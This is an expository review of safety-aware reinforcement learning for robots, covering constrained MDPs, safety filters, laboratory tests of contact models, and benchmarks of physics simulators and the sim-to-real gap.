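# The case for safety-aware reinforcement learning in robots whose true dynamics are unknown

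## The argument for safety-aware learning and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results (the reward), and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Safety-aware RL treats limits on harm separately from the reward for doing the task. The distinction hardly matters in a video game, where a mistake does no harm, but a robot arm's mistake may break a plate, damage the arm's gearbox or injure someone.

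Industrial robots have mostly avoided the problem by working where little can go wrong. An arc-welding arm in a car factory repeats one path behind a fence. The parts arrive in the same position each time, the torch does not touch them, and an interlock stops the arm when somebody opens the gate. A robot that unloads an unfamiliar dishwasher while a child reaches past it has none of these advantages. The plates are wet and of unknown weight, the rack sticks, and the robot cannot be fenced off because it has to work around people.

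### Four premises and a conclusion

The common argument for safety-aware learning rests on the differences between those two machines. It has four premises:

1. Unstructured environments, places that nobody has arranged for the robot, vary too much for engineers to program every motion.
2. Contact makes a robot's dynamics nonlinear and non-smooth. The dynamics are the rule that gives the robot's next state from its present state and its action; they are non-smooth when velocity or force jumps, as when a hand touches a table or a foot starts to slip.
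3. Nobody knows the true dynamics exactly, that is, the rule which the physical robot and its surroundings actually follow, as opposed to any model of it.
4. Errors near people and expensive machines cause harm.

The conclusion is that robots whose true dynamics are unknown must learn, but within limits. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) give nearly the whole argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*: learning on the physical robot suits tasks that nobody can model accurately, but uncontrolled exploration can do catastrophic damage.

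The record of classical robotics gives some support to the premise about variety. Liu and colleagues describe classical robotics as extremely successful in controlled environments but struggling outside them. How much variety a robot can handle without learning as it works is a separate question, and the relevant evidence comes from robots that trained in simulation before doing physical work and from companies' reports on robots in service.

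For contact, the evidence comes from laboratory measurements of real impacts. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains why contact makes control difficult. A hand that meets a surface passes abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding. Different equations govern each phase, so a safety proof that covers one phase often fails in the next. Position and force also become coupled. If an arm pushes back with 20 newtons for every millimetre it is out of place, a three-millimetre error is harmless in the air but produces 60 newtons of force against a rigid shelf. The premise does not apply equally to every task. Simple pick-and-place falls outside the survey's definition of contact-rich work because the contact stays fixed once the grip has closed. Lifting a plate out of the rack is therefore a milder case than working it into a tight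 stack.

The same impact measurements are relevant to the premise that the true dynamics are unknown. So are studies of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a simulator and the physical robot respond to the same commands. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the everyday example of a robot carrying a load whose mass distribution may not be known in advance. The evidence for the premise about harm is injury records and the standards that limit how hard a robot may strike a person.

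All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false. A robot might learn in simulation, where nothing breaks, and stop learning before it enters a kitchen. It might acquire its skills by imitation learning, which trains it to copy recorded human demonstrations. Its safety might come from speed limits, soft padding and an emergency stop, none of which involve learning. Current practice largely supports this rival view. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes training in simulation and then moving to hardware as a common approach in robotics. The dispute is thus mainly over the step from the premises to the conclusion. The relevant evidence includes theorems about safe learning, controlled comparisons between safe and ordinary learning, and reports from companies whose robots already learn at work.

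### One grasp in the language of RL

Suppose a robot is learning to lift a glass from the dishwasher and set it on a shelf. The state is everything in the present that affects what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, the position of the glass, and how hard the fingers press. Cameras and touch sensors measure only part of the state. An action is one command, such as moving the hand a centimetre and tightening the grip slightly. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that chooses the action from what the robot senses. The reward might be one point when the glass stands on the shelf and zero otherwise.

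Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A robot that always repeated its best grasp so far would never discover that holding the glass by the stem works better. In the simplest scheme, the robot picks a random action some small fraction of the time. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that random exploration wastes time on irrelevant actions and can lead to damage or injury. The robot can learn some of what it needs to know, such as how hard a squeeze breaks the glass, by breaking one. Performance also does not improve steadily. In a teaching example by Schoellig and colleagues, the performance of a simulated cart learning to balance a pole fluctuated widely during training and at times got worse. A household robot could likewise become clumsier for a time while it is still in training.

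### Three ways of not knowing the dynamics

In symbols, the dynamics take the form

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ the action, f the rule that links them to the next state, and wₜ noise. Brunke and colleagues divide the true rule into a part that engineers know beforehand and a remainder that must come from data. Ignorance of the dynamics can take three forms, and they call for different remedies.

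A model has wrong parameters when its equation has the right form but contains wrong numbers. For example, the robot's model assumes that a plate weighs 400 grams when it weighs 900. Adaptive control, an older branch of control engineering, corrects such numbers while the machine runs, but it requires an equation whose form is known in advance.

Missing effects are those the model has no term for, such as the film of water that makes two stacked plates cling together. Adjusting the modeled weight cannot reproduce them. Engineers can assume an upper bound on the total error and design for the worst case within it, which is called robust control. A loose bound makes the robot slow and overly cautious, while a bound that is too tight does not guarantee safety. Engineers can instead learn the missing effect with a flexible model, but this requires data from the situations where it occurs.

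Random disturbance, such as vibration in the floor or a jolt to the rack, is the noise term w. More data helps estimate how large these disturbances tend to be but not predict the next one, so only a margin of safety protects against them. A child who bumps the arm doesn't fit this category well, because children do not move according to a fixed probability distribution. A model that treats them as noise has left out an effect.

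Unknown dynamics alone are therefore not a reason for trial and error. If only the model's parameters were wrong, adaptive control might be enough. The case for learning is strongest when the model leaves out effects that nobody can write down as equations, and contact is the most likely source of such effects.

### Penalties and limits

An obvious way to make an RL robot careful is to subtract points for collisions. Suppose the unloading robot earns one point per plate and can follow one of three policies: work carefully, work hastily, or stand still. The hourly figures below are invented.

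| Policy | Plates | Collisions | Score, penalty 10 | Score, penalty 20 | Score, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 0.1 | 59 | 58 | −40 |
| Hasty | 90 | 2 | 70 | 50 | −1,910 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 10 points the hasty policy wins, because 30 extra plates outweigh the additional collisions. A penalty of 20 makes the careful policy best, and a penalty of 1,000 makes it best to do nothing. If a better gripper then raises the hasty policy to 120 plates an hour, its score at a penalty of 20 becomes 80 and it is the best policy again, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad a collision is. OpenAI made the same point when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated training environments. If a car earns enough money per trip, reckless driving is worth it even with a fine for each crash. The problem is starker when the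 harm is grave, and *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of weighing a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard formal problem that replaces the penalty with a limit. It keeps two separate tallies, reward r and cost c, and asks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

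Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward from following π, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is a budget that people choose. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget. If each collision adds one unit of cost and d is half a unit an hour, the hasty policy is ruled out, no matter how many plates it moves.

Many algorithms for this problem still use a penalty internally, but they adjust it as they go. If λ is the current penalty, each update is

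λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

with η a small step size. The penalty rises while measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when there is room to spare. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. They also show the cost of finding a good fixed value by hand: in a task that required a neural network to shed half its connections, the search took seven full training runs, where a constrained method needs one. On a physical robot each additional run would mean more hours of exploration near whatever it might hit. Penalties remain reasonable for soft preferences, they add, and for a robot smooth motion or low power use might count as such.

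The CMDP also has weaknesses, because its budget limits only an average. In the example above, a robot that worked hastily 21 per cent of the time would move about 66 plates an hour and still stay within the budget of half a collision. That mixture solves the formal problem, but a child who arrives during a hasty spell still faces the full risk of hasty work. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), proves that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise in this way, and that one summed reward may not be enough to single out the right mixture. In the example, at a penalty of about 15.8 points, the careful and hasty policies score the same, as does every blend of them. Stricter variants of the CMDP limit the probability of a bad outcome, or the cost in each state.

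Designers must also define the cost, and a robot whose sensors do not register a trapped finger records a cost of zero for it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from one function to another. They answer that a rule against striking people holds for any task, so designers could reuse it where they would have to write a new reward. This is a fair reason to keep cost separate from reward, but it does not help when the sensors miss the harm.

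### Three levels of safety-aware RL

Methods differ in where the limit sits and what backs it. Three levels cover them:

- External limits, level one: a separate controller stops or softens dangerous motion, and the learner experiences only the result.
- Constrained training, level two: the learner itself maximises reward subject to a limit on measured cost, as in a CMDP.
- Guaranteed safe learning, level three: a proof, under stated assumptions, shows that the limits hold throughout learning.

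External limits are the closest to ordinary safety engineering. OpenAI describes a factory arm that flails at random when training starts. A barrier, or a switch that cuts the power when someone comes near, protects the workers. Compliance, which means that an arm yields when it meets unexpected force, also belongs at this level. So does a basic safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if a model predicts that the action would break a limit. Filters don't have to slow learning down. When Schoellig and colleagues added one to their simulated cart, the cart stayed within its track limits and reached high scores in fewer trials than it did without the filter. But a cart and pole is a textbook system with well-known equations, which the dishwasher robot lacks.

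Researchers disagree about what constrained training delivers. Ray and colleagues favour constraints partly because a fixed penalty gives no protection during training. Liu and colleagues object that CMDP methods only converge to a safe final policy and often break their limits on the way. The update rule for λ supports this objection, because the penalty typically starts at zero and grows only after measured cost has exceeded the budget. Ray and colleagues concede that the CMDP framework provides no way to stay within limits while exploring. This matters little in simulation, but on a physical robot constrained training needs external limits, at least early on.

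Guaranteed safe learning is meant to close that gap. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the robot consider a finite set of candidate dynamics and enforce the limits across all of them at once. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the robot stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they tested the method in simulation and on physical robots. Liu and colleagues instead use the robot's known dynamics and known constraints to reshape its set of actions so that every available action is safe. Both approaches challenge the third premise, because a proof requires assumptions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) notes that barrier functions, a common mathematical tool for such guarantees, require detailed knowledge of the system and its surroundings.

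A safety filter moves up to level three when a proof of this kind covers it. One robot may combine levels, and the levels don't specify where training happens. Constrained training, for example, can take place entirely in a simulator. Brunke and colleagues use a different scale, which grades methods by whether they encourage safety, achieve it with a stated probability, or always guarantee it. They put the average budget of a CMDP in the weakest grade.

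### The field from 2015 to 2026

The survey by García and Fernández gave a definition of safe reinforcement learning that is still useful: learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to perform reasonably or respect safety limits "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They sorted existing work into methods that change what the learner optimises and methods that change how it explores, for instance through a teacher's advice. Much of the risk they discussed was the chance of a poor score rather than physical danger.

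By the time of the review by Brunke and colleagues, publications on safe RL had grown from tens to more than a thousand within a few years. Their contribution was to present RL and control theory in a common notation. Control theory starts from a model and proves properties of it, while RL adapts using data, usually without proof. They saw the most promise in combining the two, and noted that control was still the foundation of all robot applications.

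Zhang and colleagues extended the subject to tasks involving physical contact, and distinguished safe exploration during learning from safe execution afterwards. They also covered vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motion. Such a model may identify a glass as fragile and plan accordingly, but a compliant controller or a filter downstream still limits how hard the hand squeezes. In the terms used above, the newest robots rely on level one for physical safety.

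A forecast by Ray and colleagues from the intervening years has fared less well. They expected the difficulty of simulating people and other complex systems to move RL training from simulators into the real world. Some researchers now train on hardware or let a policy adapt after deployment, but the October 2026 review by Schoellig and colleagues still describes starting in simulation and then moving to hardware as a common approach. It also describes RL without a model of the dynamics as needing a lot of data and having no built-in safety guarantee.

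## What laboratory impact tests show about models of contact

Simulators give broadly similar predictions for a robot arm moving through empty air, but they model touching, sliding and impact differently, so their predictions are most likely to be wrong during contact. To measure these errors, researchers have dropped, thrown and rolled objects in the laboratory and compared the recorded motion with the predictions. Their measurements test the premises about contact and unknown dynamics.

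### Why contact makes motion jump

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, review the physical laws that simulators try to satisfy when rigid bodies touch. The Signorini condition covers the direction perpendicular to the surface. Two solid bodies cannot overlap, and a surface can push a body away but cannot pull it back. If d is the gap between the bodies and N the force that pushes them apart, then

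d ≥ 0, N ≥ 0 and d × N = 0

The last equation means that at least one of the two quantities is zero. A shelf exerts no force on a plate hovering above it, and a plate pressing on the shelf has no gap beneath it. During contact, the force is as large as it must be to keep the plate from sinking in, so the equation allows a force of any size while the gap stays at zero.

Under Coulomb's law, the friction force F between two surfaces can be no larger than μN, where μ is their coefficient of friction and N is the normal force pressing them together. If a sideways push is below that limit, friction cancels it and the body does not move. If the push exceeds the limit, the body slides and friction opposes the motion with its maximum force.

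For example, suppose a robot pushes sideways with 5 newtons on a 2 kg box, which presses down on a level floor with 19.6 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, friction can resist up to 5.9 newtons and the box stays put. If the coefficient is 0.2, friction can resist only 3.9 newtons, and the remaining 1.1 newtons accelerate the box at about 0.5 metres per second squared, moving it 27 centimetres in the first second. A model that overestimates the coefficient by 0.1 can therefore predict a stationary box when the real one slides.

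In a rigid model of contact, an impact changes velocity instantly. A 400-gram plate that lands on a rigid shelf at half a metre per second loses all its speed the moment it touches. No finite force can do this in zero time, so rigid models use the impulse, which is force multiplied by time and here equals 0.2 newton-seconds. If the real impact lasts 1 millisecond, the average force is 200 newtons; if it lasts 20 milliseconds, the average force is 10 newtons. The rigid model gives the same impulse in both cases, although the plate might survive 10 newtons and break at 200.

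The force that a position error produces depends on the stiffness of both the surface and the arm. If a surface pushes back with 50,000 newtons for every metre of indentation, a hand on a perfectly rigid arm presses on it with 50 newtons when its target position is one millimetre too deep. The arm in the earlier example yields by a millimetre for every 20 newtons, so it would absorb most of the error, and the force would be about 14 newtons.

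### Rigid, compliant and deformable models

*Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) sorts contact models into three families. Rigid models assume that nothing deforms and that impacts take no time. They usually need only two or three numbers, such as a coefficient of friction and a coefficient of restitution, which determines how strongly an object bounces. Compliant models give each body a rigid core and a thin soft layer, and the contact force grows as the layer compresses. The force rises and falls over time, but a nearly rigid object needs a very stiff layer, which requires the simulator to take very small time steps. Fully deformable models calculate stress and vibration throughout the body. They are the most realistic and the slowest, and they need many material properties. Much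 of their extra accuracy is useless without exact knowledge of how the object was moving before the impact.

Robot simulators mostly use rigid models or slightly softened versions of them, and they approximate the laws of contact to make the equations easier to solve. Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt the main methods in one program to see what errors each approximation causes. Some engines replace the circular limit on friction with a square one, which makes friction stronger along the diagonals. In their test, a cube that should have slid in a straight line drifted sideways. The method behind MuJoCo, a simulator popular in RL research, relaxes the Signorini condition during sliding, so objects push on each other across a small gap. The gap equals the time step multiplied by the coefficient of friction and the sliding speed, so it is 0.3 millimetres for a step of one millisecond, a coefficient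 of 0.3 and a speed of one metre per second. Le Lidec and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether this kind of error matters in robotics.

Simulated forces can be wrong even when the motion is right. When a box rests on four corners, many combinations of force at the corners produce the same motion, and some solvers choose combinations that stretch or squeeze the box for no physical reason. A real force sensor may give quite different readings. MuJoCo also softens contacts to help its solver, without deriving the amount of softness from the materials. Because all of these comparisons were made in simulation, they show only where the programs depart from the accepted laws. Experiments are needed to measure how well those laws describe real objects.

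### Several impacts at once

Even a model that obeys the laws exactly may not give a single answer. Halm and Posa (2021), in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, give the example of a phone that falls flat on the ground and lands on two corners. If both corners hit at the same moment, the phone can come to rest. If the left corner lands slightly earlier and sticks, the phone rotates, hits the ground with its right corner and pivots on that corner while the left side lifts off. If the right corner lands earlier, the mirror image happens. The order depends on differences too small for a robot's sensors to detect, and many simulators use a rule of thumb to select one order.

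Two impacts rarely happen at exactly the same moment, but when a body already rests on something, one new impact is enough to create the same ambiguity. Halm and Posa describe a simple walking machine that takes a very wide step. One standard contact model allows its rear foot to lift, slide or stay where it is. They also consider a box that slides along the floor on one corner and hits a wall. The box either stops or bounces away, depending on how the model orders the impacts. A similar ambiguity arises when a plate leans on one prong of a dishwasher rack and then strikes another.

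If a simulator always produces the same outcome, a policy trained in it may rely on a landing that the physical robot cannot repeat. Adding random noise to one prediction is a poor remedy, because the possible outcomes often do not cluster around an average. Halm and Posa calculate a whole set of physically reasonable outcomes, so that engineers can look for a controller that works for all of them. The set may include outcomes that never happen in practice, which would make such a controller more cautious than necessary. Their argument rests on mathematics and worked examples, so it shows that the models are ambiguous but not how often the ambiguity matters for a working robot.

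### Dropping a block between sheets of glass

Fazeli and colleagues tested rigid models against recorded impacts. They placed a flat plastic object between two lubricated vertical sheets of glass, so it could move and rotate only in one plane. A robot held the object through the glass with a magnet and released it above an aluminium plate at a chosen position and speed. Cameras tracked its motion 250 times a second. Of 2,000 drops, 1,718 passed checks on the tracking, such as whether energy stayed constant during free fall.

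Fazeli and colleagues compared six rigid models, each with two adjustable numbers, friction and restitution. The values that best fitted 120 drops together put the coefficient of friction between 0.062 and 0.120, depending on the model. Tilting a surface until the same materials began to slip had given 0.3, but using that value in the models made their predictions significantly worse. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to what the models leave out, including local deformation, vibration and friction that resists twisting. The fitted value compensates for these effects and no longer describes friction alone.

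They also fitted every drop separately, so that each model could match the data as closely as possible. Even then, depending on the model, only 36 to 46 per cent of the measured impulses could be reproduced exactly with permitted values of the two parameters. One reason is that none of the six models allows backspin, where friction reverses the direction in which the contact point is sliding, so changing the parameters cannot produce it.

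The percentages count near misses as misses, so they do not mean that the models failed badly on more than half the drops. When the object lands with its contact point directly below its centre of mass, the range of possible predictions shrinks to a narrow band, and a small measurement error can put the drop outside it. Fazeli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sensor error from error caused by the rigid-body assumption. No model was best throughout, and the one that most often made the best prediction, on 31 per cent of drops, also made the worst on 30 per cent.

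The proposed remedy is to learn the effect of an impact from data, either from scratch or as a correction to a rigid-body model. This supports learning, but not necessarily trial and error by a robot at work, because a machine that drops objects in a laboratory can collect the data without putting anybody at risk.

### Tossed cubes and a jumping robot

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, tested whole simulators and obtained a more favourable result. In each of Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced 550 recorded tosses of a ten-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Each simulation started from the cube's measured state and ran without correction. The errors below are averages over the whole motion, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

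| Simulator | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) | Fitted friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 ± 8.2 | 16.5 ± 20.0 | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 ± 10.8 | 21.7 ± 21.4 | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 ± 8.9 | 16.5 ± 20.2 | 0.36 |

The simulated cube was on average 1.4 to 2.5 centimetres from the real one. These are best-case figures, because Acosta and colleagues tuned the simulators on the same tosses they used to score them. The fitted friction coefficient again differed from the value measured in a tilting test, which was 0.18 here. It also differed between simulators, so a coefficient that works in one may be wrong in another.

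All three simulators captured inelastic impacts, those with little bounce, surprisingly well, but they generally failed to reproduce elasticity. In most tosses the missing bounce made little difference. Occasionally, though, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. These cases account for much of the spread in the rotation errors. All three simulators also failed on some of the same tosses, often those in which an edge or corner of the cube hit the table while sliding.

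The second experiment used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues replayed the measured motor torques in Drake and MuJoCo and compared the first 50 milliseconds around each landing. They left out Bullet because it had no built-in way to represent the inertia of Cassie's motors and gears. Both simulators closely matched the vertical speed of the robot's pelvis, including its change during impact. They were less accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet and twisted. The simulated feet touched the ground only at points, which could not resist twisting as the contact area of a real foot can.

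Many different values of stiffness and damping worked about equally well, so Acosta and colleagues concluded that engineers may not need to measure contact properties exhaustively. They consider simulators suitable for designing and checking controllers that involve impacts. This does not contradict the plastic block results, because Fazeli and colleagues asked whether a model could match an individual impulse exactly, while Acosta and colleagues asked how closely a simulator could follow the overall motion.

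Both experiments show that error remains after careful fitting, but they do not show that it matters for a particular task. A two-centimetre error is unimportant when a robot drops a towel into a laundry basket, but it makes the robot fail when it has to push a plug into a socket. The simulations also ran without feedback, whereas a working robot can usually see where an object has gone and adjust. Some training methods are also designed to tolerate model error.

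Matching real motion is not enough to show that a simulator can predict harm. Both studies compared motion rather than directly measured contact forces, and Acosta and colleagues found that MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces than the other simulators. A simulated robot could therefore appear to handle a glass gently when the real impact would be sharper.

### Rigid objects in newer simulators

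Robot learning has since moved to simulators that run thousands of copies of a scene at once on graphics processors. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, compared seven of them with a physical experiment. They rolled a steel ball down a wooden slope into a stack of 27 two-centimetre wooden cubes and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds, repeating this 16 times. They set the masses, friction and bounciness in the simulators from laboratory measurements instead of tuning them to the result.

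For six of the simulators, the average mismatch with the real positions was between 2.5 and 5.4 centimetres. For the seventh, Madrona, it was 212 centimetres, because the simulated cubes met too little friction and kept sliding. The comparison pairs simulated cubes with real ones to minimise the total distance between them, so it measures how the cubes scatter, not the path of any one cube. The figures therefore cannot be compared directly with those for the tossed cube, and they do not show whether simulators have improved since 2021.

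In Isaac Lab, ManiSkill and MuJoCo Warp, copies of the scene that started identically ended up more than four centimetres apart on average. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and a chain of collisions magnifies the difference. In Genesis, MJX and MuJoCo Playground, copies within one run stayed identical. Repeatable results can still be wrong, and Genesis's prediction was off by 4.8 centimetres.

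A contact error in a simulator can decide whether a robot succeeds. Zhou, Wu and colleagues found such an error in PhysX, the physics engine behind several widely used simulators (*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, 2026). In one simulated test of LingBot-VA, a neural network that predicts future video together with the robot's actions, the robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single time step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out and the test counted as a failure.

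Zhou and colleagues traced such events to a numerical threshold in the collision detection of the physics engine, PhysX. The engine mishandled the tiny triangles that make up a thin wall and registered an overlap, typically of about 21 millimetres, between surfaces that were actually some 15 millimetres apart. PhysX does not allow surfaces to overlap, so it removes any overlap at once. Clearing 21.5 millimetres in a four-millisecond step takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. On five tasks that involved placing objects in thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained such an event, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. With a smaller threshold, the false contacts disappeared and the network succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts instead of 89.

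Softer contact handled overlaps better. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket at 300 different poses, PhysX threw it in 91 per cent of them and MuJoCo, with its default settings, in 5 per cent. So the softness that Le Lidec and colleagues criticise as unphysical can have practical advantages. The example also gives some support to training in simulation, because the cause was a software fault that engineers could find and repair. But the success rate alone did not reveal the fault. The fault made a policy look worse than it was, and an error in the other direction could hide a real weakness.

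Developers are adding more detailed physics to simulators, often without testing it on a robot. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) presents 25 simulations of unusual kinds of contact, such as playing a drum and peeling off a label. One check compares the time a drumstick stays on the drum with published measurements. Such checks are useful, but they test individual effects rather than the behaviour of a whole robot. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial tasks, states that none of its results have been compared with a physical robot. It leaves open which physical details a simulator needs to rank policies in the same order as real hardware would.

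### Soft objects and cloth

Soft objects are harder to model than blocks and cubes because their shape is part of the state. Their material properties can also be hard to obtain. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which pairs simulated tasks with real ones, measured the sizes and masses of its objects but had to estimate the elasticity of a jelly.

Researchers have directly measured contact forces on at least one soft object that resembles a person. For *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), they had a robot arm press on the forearm and abdomen of a padded medical manikin and recorded how the force grew with the depth of the dent. They then adjusted the simulated body until its force curves matched the measured ones. Matching forces comes closer to what a safety engineer needs than comparing positions does. The calibration covers only pressing,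 because the researchers did not measure how the padding recovered. The simulated upper arm uses the forearm's values without a test of its own, and the padding may not yield as human tissue does.

Cloth has received the most attention. In *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) used laboratory instruments to measure how fabrics stretch and bend. They then used a depth camera to record two robot arms lifting, flinging and folding real garments, and compared the recordings with simulations in PyBullet, Isaac Sim and their own program, GarmentDynamics. In tests that moved the grasped points of the cloth directly, GarmentDynamics had the lowest average error for all seven garments and all three actions.

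GarmentDynamics was much less accurate for fast motions, however. For a T-shirt, its error was about three times as large in flinging as in folding. Errors also grew for thicker and longer garments. When the simulations included the grippers, slipping and weak grasps added further error. GarmentDynamics does not yet handle wet fabric, which would be a serious gap for a robot that unloads a washing machine.

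A test of another cloth simulator, FLASH, shows how errors build up over a single movement. In *Enabling Robust Cloth Manipulation via Inference-Time Simulator-in-the-Loop Refinement* (2026), researchers recorded a robot arm folding a cloth diagonally, then replayed the arm's path in the simulator without correcting the cloth along the way. The median error between the simulated and real cloth was 13.6 millimetres. The error was 7 to 9 millimetres while the arm approached and grasped the cloth, and grew as the arm dragged the cloth. Some of the error comes from the measurement itself, which was off by 5.2 millimetres even when the cloth lay flat and undisturbed.

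In *FabricBench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) focused on contact between cloth and gripper. They recorded a movement that a real two-armed robot uses to reliably grasp, hold and release a T-shirt. They then replayed it 45 times in each of four simulator configurations, three existing ones and one with their own contact model. Style3D and VBD are cloth solvers in Newton, an open-source physics engine.

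| Configuration | Grasped | Held | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 | – |
| Newton, VBD | 39 of 45 | 39 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Newton, Style3D | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Newton, Style3D with the new contact model | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

The failed releases result partly from how simulators approximate Coulomb's law. Real friction holds a fabric still until the pull exceeds a limit. Many simulators smooth out this threshold and let the fabric creep under any load. To stop it from slipping out of the gripper, users raise the coefficient of friction above its real value. But fabric also wraps around the finger, where the holding force grows exponentially with the coefficient. For half a turn around a finger, a coefficient of 0.3 multiplies the force by 2.6, while a coefficient of 1 multiplies it by 23. With the raised coefficient, the fabric stays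 on the finger after the gripper opens.

The new model stores where each piece of fabric first stuck and allows no creep below the friction limit, so it can use a realistic friction coefficient. It also checks for contact across each whole triangle of the simulated fabric instead of only at the corners. When Hu and colleagues removed that check, the T-shirt came off the fingers in only 7 of 20 trials. The complete simulator's error against recordings of real garments was about 39 per cent lower than Isaac Sim's. It still leaves out the sharp rise in stiffness when cloth is fully compressed.

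Hu and colleagues also trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on simulated demonstrations of six fabric tasks and ran it on a physical robot without further training. Tasks that were harder in simulation were nearly always harder in reality, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is evidence that a simulator with an inexact contact model can still show which fabric tasks will be difficult for a policy. The success rates could still differ between simulation and reality, and the order is somewhat uncertain because there were only six tasks, with 20 physical trials of each.

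## What training in simulation can and cannot make up for

The fabric experiments give some support to the rival view that robots need not learn on hardware at all. If a simulator with inexact contact can show which tasks will be difficult, it may also be accurate enough for training. Engineers could then stop updating the policy before they install it on the robot. This approach works only if a policy that does its task and stays within its limits in the simulator also does both on hardware.

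### Where simulation and hardware differ

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish how much two environments differ from how much a policy's performance differs between them. A policy that tolerates a wide range of friction may perform equally well in simulation and on the robot, even if the simulator's friction is wrong. But because training favours whatever scores well, a policy may also learn to exploit a fault in the simulator and then fail on the robot.

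Contact is only one source of the gap. The survey describes many others, including these:

| Source | Common simplification | On the robot | How to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Torque follows the command instantly | Motors lag, gears have play, a weak battery lowers the maximum torque | Replay a motion in free air at several speeds and loads |
| Delay | Messages arrive at once | Messages arrive late or get lost | Look for a time shift between the recordings |
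| Object geometry | Smooth, simplified shapes | Rims, dents and irregular surfaces | Compare where and when contact begins |
| Sensing | Ideal images with simple random noise | Glare, drift, missing depth at edges | Render the recorded scene and compare the images |
| Success criteria | The program has exact positions and contacts | A sensor or a person judges the result | Score the same recording by both tests |

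Most of these checks start from a replay. Engineers record the commands that a physical robot received and the states that followed, then send the same commands to the simulated robot without correcting it along the way. The replay error is the average squared distance between the two sequences of states:

E = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(simulated) − sₜ(real)‖²

where T is the number of time steps. The total shows how large the gap is, and the pattern of errors helps to find the cause. Suppose a joint turns at 1 radian per second and the simulator leaves out a delay of 40 milliseconds. The real joint is then 0.04 radians behind, which puts the hand of a 70-centimetre arm 2.8 centimetres behind its simulated position. At a quarter of the speed the hand is only 0.7 centimetres behind. A badly calibrated joint would instead be off by the same angle at every speed.

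A replay does not test the cameras, because its commands are fixed in advance and do not depend on camera images. Sensing therefore needs a separate comparison of images. A replay also covers only the situations in the recording. Like the tests with tossed cubes, it leaves out the feedback that a working policy would use.

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison to diagnose failures. The robot predicts the result of each skill, for example whether an object will end up inside a box. When the real result differs from the prediction, the robot rebuilds the scene in simulation and runs the same skill there. If the object misses the simulated box too, the simulator was adequate and the prediction was wrong, so the robot generates and learns from more simulated examples of that situation. If the simulated skill succeeds, Huang and colleagues attribute the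 failure to the sim-to-real gap, which more such examples would not fix.

Two of the differences in the survey matter especially for safety. Simulated people usually follow preset paths or react in simple ways, so a policy could learn to rely on people stepping aside. Physical robots also often have protective mechanisms that the simulator lacks, such as virtual walls that the arm is not allowed to cross. These limits change how the robot responds to commands, so they can put a frozen policy in situations that did not occur during training. Engineers can reduce this problem by including the same limits in the simulation.

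### Correcting the simulator

System identification adjusts a simulator's parameters until the simulated motion matches recordings from the robot. The robot makes test movements, and a search program then replays them in the simulator with different masses, friction coefficients and delays, keeping the values that give the smallest error. Engineers should check those values on movements that the search did not use. Many also repeat the process after the trained policy has run on the robot, because the policy reaches states that the test movements missed.

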